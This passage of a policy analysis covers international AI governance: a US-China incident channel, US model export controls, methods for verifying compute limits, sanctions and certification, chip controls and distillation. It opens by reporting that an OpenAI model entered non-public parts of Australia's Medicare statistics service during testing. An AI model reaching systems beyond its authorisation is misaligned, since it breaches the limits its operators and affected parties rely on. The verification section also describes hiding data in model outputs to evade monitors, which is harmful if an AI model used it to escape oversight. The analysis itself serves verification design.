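Even a well-run US-China channel would leave out other countries. OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia most needed to know about the incident, but it would have no part in a US-China channel.

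These incidents also weaken the American argument that a technological lead provides safety. A lead may help against Chinese attackers, but in both cases the danger came from a leading American developer. The company with the most capable agents is often the first to discover what they can do when a test goes wrong. How much protection a lead offers therefore depends on whether the greater threat is hostile use by China or accidents at leading developers.

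### What the June model controls cost allies

The leadership strategy depends on other countries buying American AI. The administration's AI Action Plan aims to get other countries to use American models, chips and technical standards. In June 2026, however, the administration told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied to people in allied countries as well as rival ones. Anthropic withdrew both models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July.

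Cameron Kerry, a co-author of the Brookings paper on networks, criticises the order in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). He argues that it treated allies as adversaries and encouraged them to build their own AI. Foreign diplomats had already complained to him that Project Glasswing, a pre-release review of the Mythos model, was at first open only to American participants. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe.

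Kerry compares the episode with Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, but this alarmed people in other countries. European customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and the EU's highest court later struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

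The comparison is limited because Snowden exposed surveillance that had been secret for years, whereas the model controls were public and lasted less than three weeks. Kerry also reports that the governments of 46 countries are funding about 135 sovereign AI projects, but many probably began before June, so the number doesn't measure how much harm the order did. Still, foreign companies learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight. A few weeks later, Moonshot gave them a nearly comparable alternative by releasing Kimi K3's weights.

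Kerry does not give the government's reasons for the order. The Commerce Department used export controls, which American law permits for national security and foreign policy. A plausible reason is that officials feared foreign users would use the models to attack American computer systems, and wanted time to test the models or strengthen defences. That could justify a short delay, but a ban based on nationality was a crude way to achieve it, because it excluded a programmer at a British hospital and did nothing to stop an American criminal.

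*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the government's recent interventions as a de facto licensing system. The administration denies requiring licences, and its formal policy is a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. Yet for a company in Paris, the June order had much the same effect as a global rule on AI, although the US government made it alone and France had no vote.

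Kerry wants Congress to establish a regular process for reviewing foundation models. He also proposes that the United States work through the G7 and the network of testing institutes to examine the most advanced models with its partners. Allies would then at least know what worried American officials before losing access. This would not require a global authority, and Washington could still block a release it considered dangerous. But Washington would have to share information about its best models with other governments earlier than it has been willing to.

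## Whether compliance can be checked

The United States and China could agree on an incident channel without inspecting each other because neither gave anything up. Under a limit on training, however, a government that complied while the other secretly trained a stronger model would have done better not to sign. When an interviewer asked Vice-President J.D. Vance in May 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he was unsure whether to support a pause because China might carry on, asking, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" The exchange appears in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a design for monitoring data centres.

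Much of the disagreement between supporters of a treaty and supporters of national leadership is about whether anyone could detect cheating in time. But better inspections would not persuade a government that expected to win the race and control the result.

### Three jobs for inspectors

Inspectors would have to find undeclared computing sites, confirm what the declared sites were doing, and check how developers used the finished models. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will exploit whichever check is weakest. Perfect monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if a state could easily hide another one.

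Three of the five researchers in that group work at RAND, an American research institute. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, chips, machine learning and international relations. They asked the specialists to point out errors and omissions, or to answer narrow technical questions. They did not poll them on whether verification would work, so the judgements about readiness are the researchers' own.

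One group of researchers sorted the most promising methods for checking compliance into six "layers": security features inside chips, devices that tap the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be seven in eight. But some layers could fail together. For example, a security service that frightened employees into silence would defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

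Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical access, arguing that inspectors can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, if there is no technical way to verify a chip's location, inspectors can count the chips in person. Their November 2024 report also estimates how long some methods would take to prepare, and the figures in years below come from it.

| Method | What it can detect | Secrets at risk | Readiness | Main weakness |
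|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Chips missing from declared sites | Number and location of chips | Registry: under a year. Remote location checks: 2–4 years | Chips sold before tracking began |
| On-site inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | Layout and equipment of a data centre | Chip counts: under a year | Reaches only sites that inspectors know about and may enter |
| Signals from chips and networks | Work that does not match a declaration | Possibly code, data and weights | Mostly needs further development | Imprecise from outside the chip, hard to secure inside it |
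| Re-running samples of work | False accounts of training or use | Code, data and weights, unless the computers are secure | Small experiments only | Invented records might pass |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know about | Anything the staff know about | Could start soonest | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Potentially anything | Already in use | Other states may be unable to confirm the evidence |

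### Finding undeclared sites

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and trace it to a declared data centre. Inspectors might later check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal from a server. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in a fibre-optic cable, so if the signal and reply take two milliseconds in total, the chip can be at most about 200 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device reply in its place, so this method needs more work than a simple registry.

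A register of sites would also give an enemy a list of targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Chips that companies already own are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. The large data centres that Epoch AI had identified held only 15 percent of the chips.

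Satellite images can help identify large data centres, which have distinctive cooling equipment. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested software designed to detect data centres in these images. It recognised every site in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 H100 chips need, but missed all four smaller sites. The sample was very small. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

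The size of site that inspectors must be able to find depends on the limit they enforce. The times below assume each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Visibility | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly detectable if nobody hides it | 3 days | 10 months |
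| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Resembles many commercial buildings | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a shipping container | 10 months | 79 years |

A state could break the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP with a site of 1,000 chips, which is much harder to find than the larger sites it would need to exceed 10^26 FLOP in a reasonable time. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried to. This is the sceptics' best evidence, and it matters most for the strictest limits, which advocates of a halt prefer.

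Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared included no method for finding hidden sites. Both relied on controlling chips already known to exist.

The optimists' best reply is that secret chips could become easier to find. Only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If inspectors controlled the supply of new chips, a state could not keep adding to a secret stock, and inspectors would have to account for the old chips only once, when the agreement began. But better training methods would let a hidden site achieve more with the same chips.

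### Confirming what a declared site does

At a declared site, inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and check that nobody had moved or altered the equipment, all without seeing any code. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, they could have the power cut off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutdown as a reliable last resort, but it would also stop permitted work, such as running a hospital's software.

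Scher and Thiergart's most practical suggestion is to divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and restrict the flow of data between groups. In ordinary large-scale training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full set of corrections takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, whereas a written answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes. A slow connection between groups could therefore carry the answers but make a large training run impractical. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing the model.

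A connection slow enough to prevent training might also prevent the model from producing video. Developers could also find ways to train with less communication, which would make a limit designed for today's methods too loose.

Other methods measure what the chips are doing. A power meter reveals little confidential information about a model, but it gives only a rough idea of the work the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues report that chips can run at from below 1 percent to about 90 percent of their theoretical speed, depending on the task and the software. Network taps would provide more detail, but a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to record samples or analyse the data immediately. Nobody has fully worked out how to tell from such data which program the chips ran.

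The chip could provide the clearest evidence by keeping a signed record of its work. But its owner, designer and manufacturer might all be helping the government that wants to cheat, and existing security features are unlikely to withstand that. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. Some hardware faults cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

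#### What people could reveal

Training a frontier model has usually involved hundreds of people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Anyone involved in a training run that violated an agreement might reveal the violation, deliberately or by giving an inconsistent answer in an interview.

Baker and colleagues suggest that employees should regularly visit an office that the inspecting side controls. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. The two governments would agree on the questions in advance to protect trade secrets. Such programmes need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know about violations.

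National intelligence agencies can check compliance without the other government's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it got its evidence, and a country without good intelligence of its own would have to trust an ally or a rival. Stronger security around model weights would also make this kind of spying harder.

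### Checking a training run without seeing the weights

Suppose the United States and China agree that no training run may exceed 10^25 operations, and a developer in each country declares a run of 8 × 10^24. An inspector from each country must check the other country's declaration without seeing the developer's weights, which neither government will share. Baker and colleagues describe most of the components needed for such a check, but nobody has yet combined them at this scale.

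#### Fixing the records

During training, the American developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It keeps these checkpoints but gives the Chinese inspector a hash of each one, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Nobody can practically recover the weights from the hash, but if the developer later changes the file, the hash will no longer match. The developer also supplies hashes of its code and training data.

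#### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a standard language model at six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 13.3 trillion tokens would therefore need:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.33 × 10^13) ≈ 8 × 10^24 operations

The size of the model and its data may be trade secrets, so a secure computer could do the calculation and show the inspector only whether the result was below the limit.

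Both sides would have to trust that computer. China could supply the machines and guard them against tampering, while the United States controlled the room, searched people as they left and limited the information that came out. Baker and colleagues call such a facility a trusted cluster.

#### Re-running part of the work

The calculation proves nothing if the developer invented the training records. The inspector therefore chooses some pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random. For each pair, the trusted cluster repeats the declared training from the first checkpoint and reports only whether the result matches the second.

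If a fraction *p* of the segments is false, checking *k* random segments will expose at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Sixty checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching a developer who falsified 5 percent of the segments. For a run divided into 10,000 segments, those checks would repeat 0.6 percent of the training and take about three days on 500 chips.

A developer who falsified only 0.1 percent of the segments would be much harder to catch. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would give a 96 percent chance of detection, but in this example that means repeating almost a third of the training. Tests that need less computation would have to be run on every segment to supplement the random checks. For instance, the cluster could check for a sudden jump in the weights, which might mean the developer had joined the records of two different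 runs.

Results may also differ slightly even when the developer is honest, because chips round numbers differently or add them in a different order. An inspector who accepts no difference may therefore fail an honest developer, but accepting large differences makes cheating easier.

#### Accounting for the remaining chip time

The inspector still has to make sure that the developer did not use the same data centre for additional, secret training. Suppose the site has 10,000 H100 chips and the check covers 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. One of the formulas that Baker and colleagues propose is:

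chip-days explained = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per chip-day × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the software achieves. At 40 percent utilisation, the declared run accounts for about 231,000 chip-days. The developer says it used the remaining chip-days mainly to answer customers' questions, and the inspector checks samples of that work too.

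If 10 percent of the site's chip time were unexplained, the developer could have performed another 3 × 10^24 operations, enough to push the declared run over the limit. To rule that out, the inspector would have to account for about 94 percent of the chip time. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, the same unexplained 10 percent could hide three complete runs at the limit.

The assumed utilisation matters just as much. If the developer achieved 50 percent, the declared run took only 185,000 chip-days. The other 46,000 could provide 2 × 10^24 secret operations, just enough to reach the limit. The inspector should therefore assume very efficient software. But then an honest developer with slower software could not account for all its chip time, so Baker and colleagues suggest offering such developers technical help.

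If everything matched, the Chinese inspector would learn that the American developer's account was probably true and that the site had too little spare capacity for a violation. The weights would never leave American control. The inspector would still not know whether the United States had another site.

### Checking how a model is used

Some rules would apply to finished models. For example, an agreement might require developers to test, before selling access to a model, whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. A dishonest developer could submit a safer model for the test than the one it sold. To prevent this, inspectors could compare a hash of the tested model with a hash of the model running in the data centre, then re-run a random sample of customers' requests to see whether the tested model gives the same answers.

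The company would have to keep those requests, which might include medical records or government secrets. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of answering. Privacy is the main difficulty, so they suggest keeping a small sample for perhaps a few days.

Confidential testing has already begun on a small scale. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology. In the United States, NIST (2026) reports that developers frequently give models with reduced or absent safeguards to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that officials can test them in classified settings. This much access is possible when a developer trusts the government doing the tests, but a Chinese agency could not expect the same access to an American model.

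Checks on use also weaken as the use gets smaller. Baker and colleagues focus on work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A criminal might need only a few chips to run a model for a cyberattack, and most of their methods would not detect this. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside closely monitored data centres, but this cannot work for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

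### How much is ready

According to both reports, governments could start with inspections, registers and whistleblower programmes, but most of the technical methods need years of work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a secure processor to sit beside existing chips would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Chips that could withstand tampering by a powerful state would probably take longer.

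Those estimates assume that somebody does the work. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for such processors in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware after a 2025 announcement. Both sums came from philanthropic funders and are tiny compared with the cost of a leading model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that proposals for international control still depend on tools that do not exist at the necessary standard, including reliable meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

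The design by Cankaya and colleagues, published in June 2026, addresses part of this problem. Their device would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and calculate hashes of everything that passed through. An inspector could later demand the original data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. Each government would watch the other's components through optical splitters, which copy the light signal in a cable, so neither would have to trust a processor the other had made.

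The researchers have so far only simulated the device. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, whereas a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They argue that existing network equipment is fast enough, and that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The design still has a serious gap, because a developer could hide information in a model's ordinary answers by slightly changing their wording. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could go undetected. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens per second, that would be 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the developer controls all the answers.

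One promising remedy is to make a model always give exactly the same answer to the same input, so that inspectors could detect any change by running the model again. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes this possible in a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed. An improvement a developer made for its own product could therefore also make an international agreement easier to check.

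### Which proposals need strong verification

Trade clauses need little verification of this kind. If a country refuses to accept a foreign audit or shuts out a foreign AI product, the exporter will notice. The evidence is usually a law, a regulation or a rejected application. Inspectors would need access to a model only if the dispute was about the quality of an audit.

An incident channel can also begin without inspections. The United States could not be sure that China had reported every accident, but it would still benefit from the warnings it received. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* covers the testing practices that the network of government institutes recommends. Governments can adopt these practices without inspections too, because a government that ignored them would gain no obvious advantage over one that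 followed them.

To check compliance with the G7 code, outsiders must be able to verify that companies do what they report, although an independent evaluator inside the company may be enough. An agency that inspected frontier projects for rival governments would need the confidential methods in the training example, and it could not rely on the developer's own government to tell the truth.

The wording of a rule can make compliance easier to check. Baker and colleagues observe that a cap on how many chips a state may own requires inspectors to find and count the chips, but not to learn how they are used. A rule that a developer must run a certain safety test is easier still in one respect, because the developer only has to prove that it ran the test and nobody has to search the country for hidden data centres. A ban on training models above a certain size requires inspectors both to find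 the chips and to learn how they are used.

A halt would require the most checking, because inspectors would have to enforce the MIRI draft's limits on research as well as find chips and check training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but acknowledges that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Inspectors could monitor the chips used for large experiments, but if a few people worked out a method on ordinary computers, inspectors might not learn of it unless one of those people talked.

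## What would make states comply

Inspectors can report a violation, but other governments have to decide what to do about it. They can threaten to punish violators or offer members benefits that violators would lose. How large the punishment or benefit must be depends heavily on how often inspectors catch violations.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a government would gain *G* by secretly breaking an agreement, and the other members have a chance *p* of detecting the breach. If they do, the government loses its gain and suffers a cost *C*. On average, cheating doesn't pay if:

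*pC* > (1 − *p*)*G*

Let *G* be 10. With a 50 percent chance of detection, *C* must exceed 10. With a 20 percent chance, it must exceed 40.

The assumption that a state caught cheating loses its gain is often too optimistic. A trade ban doesn't delete a model, so a government that had secretly trained one could keep using it. In that case *pC* must exceed the full gain *G*, which raises the minimum *C* by 10 at every probability of detection.

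| Chance of detection | Cost needed if the cheat loses its gain | Cost needed if the cheat keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 50 percent | 10 | 20 |
| 20 percent | 40 | 50 |
| 5 percent | 190 | 200 |

The formula also assumes that the other members will carry out the punishment, although sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them. If members follow through only half the time, the 40 in the table becomes 80. Delay weakens the threat further, because a trade dispute can take over two years to reach the first penalty and a government may care much more about what a model can do for it now. The formula does not account for false accusations, or for a small state that breaks a rule only because it has too few trained officials to supervise its companies.

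*G* also depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. A leader who expected to control it might put *G* in the thousands, which no trade sanction could match, while one who feared losing control might put it below zero. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing methods, but not for predicting what Washington or Beijing would do.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues set out a detailed plan for punishing noncompliance through trade. The twelve researchers, two of whom worked at Microsoft, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies or individual models.

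The IAIO would develop minimum standards with national regulators and companies, and each country would write them into its own law. The organisation would then assess whether the law met the standards and whether the country could enforce it. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Their plan would let a developer train above that threshold if it satisfied the regulator, while MIRI's draft treaty would ban such training. Data centres would have to account for the chips they bought and refuse to rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

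Certified countries would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling uncertified countries advanced chips, models and other things needed to build AI. Suppose a country lost its certificate because its regulator had ignored an unlicensed training run. Its software companies could no longer sell products built on domestic models to certified countries, and its data centres would struggle to buy new chips. The government could regain the certificate by enforcing its own law.

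Governments are reluctant to punish violators because each would normally prefer that others bear the cost of sanctions. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law before it could get a certificate. The bans would then take effect by default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change the law. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch. If a major market left, others might follow, and the agreement could weaken or collapse.

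Under certification, each country's own regulator would examine its developers, which would protect commercial secrets. But rival countries would have to trust a regulator that might have helped hide a violation. Certification is therefore better at correcting weak supervision than at catching a government that cheats.

Poorer countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, which would cost less than building their own agencies. Powerful countries would probably want extra influence. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

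The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, meaning all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues chose this scope because they expect arms control to be slow and because companies do most frontier development.

#### Models in aviation, shipping and banking

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground planes itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if their government falls short of ICAO standards. The International Maritime Organization also audits governments, and ports may detain or turn away ships from a country that fails. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, publicly lists countries with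 weak controls.

Trager and colleagues find the results encouraging. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. But better aircraft must explain much of the improvement in air safety, and a country can pass a law against money laundering without catching many launderers.

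AI is also much harder to stop at a border than a plane or a ship. Trager and colleagues want certified countries to exclude products if any AI used in developing them came from an uncertified country. A customs officer can't tell which model helped to design a toaster by looking at it. Software is harder still to control, because a company can download an open-weight model, adapt it and sell the result under its own name. Trager and colleagues recognise that controlling software will require new methods. They argue that trade law's exceptions for health and security would allow the bans, but it would be difficult to justify excluding a safe toaster on either ground.

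### What earlier trade bans achieved

#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent. It restricted trade in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) with countries that had not joined. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the restrictions were meant to keep manufacturers from moving their factories to those countries. Countries that imported CFCs also risked losing their supply if they stayed out.

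The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that only 46 countries initially ratified the treaty, but these included the major producers. Every country had ratified it by 2009. This supports Trager and colleagues' suggestion that a small group could start a certification scheme and expand it later. For foundation models, however, a comparable founding group would have to include both the United States and China.

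The effect of the trade bans is hard to separate from that of the rewards. Developing countries got extra time to phase out the chemicals, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. Industry was also finding substitutes, so members gave up much less than they would by halting AI development.

The Protocol's members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronic parts. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. A product designed with the help of an uncertified AI model would raise the same problem, since the finished product may contain no trace of the model.

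Smuggling and secret production continued even under the Montreal Protocol, a successful treaty. A briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, describes a study of 20 countries whose licensing systems for the controlled chemicals varied widely and had received little evaluation (EIA, 2025). After 2012, factories in eastern China released large amounts of a banned CFC. Scientists noticed because the gas reached monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action. Foreign monitoring stations could not detect a secret training run this way, because it releases nothing they could measure.

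#### Financial blacklists

The evidence on the FATF's lists is more divided. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that international banks moved money away from listed countries, and that the lists significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. On this account, the FATF hardly needed governments to penalize listed countries because the banks already did.

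Later researchers, using a more complete record of the listings, found no statistically significant link between a listing and cross-border bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Banks can consult many other lists and buy detailed reports on individual customers, so they may learn little from a country's place on the FATF's list. Governments still changed their laws, apparently because they believed a listing would hurt them.

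Both accounts agree that the lists persuaded governments to pass laws. If the later researchers are right, an AI certificate might influence governments even if losing it did little economic damage, at least until governments noticed how small the damage was. But governments that act out of fear of losing investment may pass laws without enforcing them much. The IAIO would therefore have to assess what regulators actually do, as Trager and colleagues propose.

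Penalties on a country can hurt people who broke no rule. Stricter financial regulation after 2008, including that of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), appears to have made it harder for exporters in developing countries to finance their trade. An AI ban could similarly hurt a software company that followed every standard if its government did not.

### What US chip controls have achieved

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the closest thing to a test of trade denial for AI. They have been in force since 2022, but Chinese companies have reduced their effect, partly by renting American chips in other countries. A developer in Beijing could send its training code to a data centre in Malaysia and get the trained model back over the internet without importing any chips.

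#### The remote-access rule

A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the existing controls (BIS, 2026).

According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

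If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 760 chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule should therefore prevent a Chinese company from training a frontier model in one foreign data centre without a licence. But 760 chips could reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the MIRI draft, in 38 days. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold, which makes it harder to split a training run between sites. A company might still rent small amounts of computing power from unconnected sites for work that doesn't require the chips to communicate, such as answering customers' questions.

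The rule also puts pressure on other countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers more likely than most to let chips reach China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States. As in Trager and colleagues' plan, a whole country can suffer for poor supervision, but here the United States alone writes the standard, judges compliance and chooses the penalty.

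Smuggled chips are harder to control than rented ones. A data centre can cut off a customer, but a supplier has no simple way to switch off chips that smugglers have already delivered. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips.

#### Whether the controls work

The best evidence that denying chips to Chinese AI companies hurts them comes from people who know the companies' plans. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Z.AI (also called Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

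Unnamed sources made these forecasts a week after the rule took effect. Nearly four years after the controls began, Moonshot still released a model that one ranking placed third in the world. Z.AI has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but the delay has been much shorter than a halt to frontier development would require.

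US controls on chip exports to China don't show whether denying trade makes a state comply, because the United States has not offered to sell China advanced chips if it adopts safety standards or admits inspectors. China therefore has a strong reason to make its own chips and little reason to change its rules on AI. To enforce rules by withholding chips, governments would have to specify what a country must do to get them back.

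The controls may also damage cooperation on other matters. The Treasury Department, whose secretary leads the AI talks with China, helped write the rule. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new restrictions could test the improvement in US-China relations.

China can respond in kind. In October 2026 it proposed its own export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and APIs, but China would more closely control transferring the technology or running it on foreign servers. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers have built products on Chinese open models. Under the proposed controls, these developers would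 keep the copies they already had but might not get the next version.

### Distillation

Developers can also get around a chip shortage through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the answers of a more powerful "teacher".

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times.

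Distillation weakens chip controls because the student model learns from work done on the teacher model's chips. But the student can't reproduce all of the teacher's abilities and still needs computing power of its own. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether distillation, the use of one model's answers to build another, is legitimate. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing systems, but distillation is not in itself illegal. American officials told Chinese regulators in July that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no specific commitment.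 In September the US government publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the American account justifies a crackdown and the Chinese one credits domestic engineers. The delay to GLM-5.5 offers some independent evidence. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that American companies' safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. If so, distillation matters a good deal to at least one leading Chinese company, though not necessarily more than other factors.

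American companies have to enforce these safeguards themselves, by spotting suspicious customers among millions of ordinary ones. A student asking for help with a proof and a company collecting training data may send the same question. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the companies' efforts and the new chip rule as together putting pressure on Chinese developers. An international agreement that relied on withholding chips would also need companies to enforce such safeguards. Even then, it would not stop developers from training on the outputs of open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own computer.

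### Rewards for compliance

Rewards can partly make up for weak sanctions. In the earlier example with a 20 percent chance of detection, the loss from being caught cheating had to exceed 40. If a state would lose only 25 from sanctions, membership benefits worth more than 15 would make up the difference, as long as the other members withdrew them when they discovered the breach.

In an agreement, access to a model through an API is a better incentive than a copy of the weights, because the provider can cut it off. Rented computing power has the same advantage over exported chips. The American rule of November 2026 restricts this kind of access. The government could in principle use the rule's licences as a reward by granting them to companies that accept safety tests or inspections.

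Rewards also work better than threats on a government that wants to comply but can't. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its aviation officials. When Russia could not meet its 1996 deadline under the Montreal Protocol, the protocol's members supported financial help for closing its factories but also restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals. For AI, Trager and colleagues propose offering to monitor companies on a government's behalf, which would serve the same purpose.

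Rewards are expensive when they work, because every member that complies can claim them, whereas nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Existing members would have to supply computing power year after year, and some countries might exaggerate their reluctance to join in order to get more.

The greatest difficulty is again with the leading powers. Access to an American model could be very valuable to Kenya, but it would mean less to China, which has nearly comparable models of its own. China would find chips much more attractive, but it could also use them to train the models that the agreement prohibited. The United States would therefore probably want inspectors in the data centres before it delivered any chips.

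### Sabotage as a deterrent

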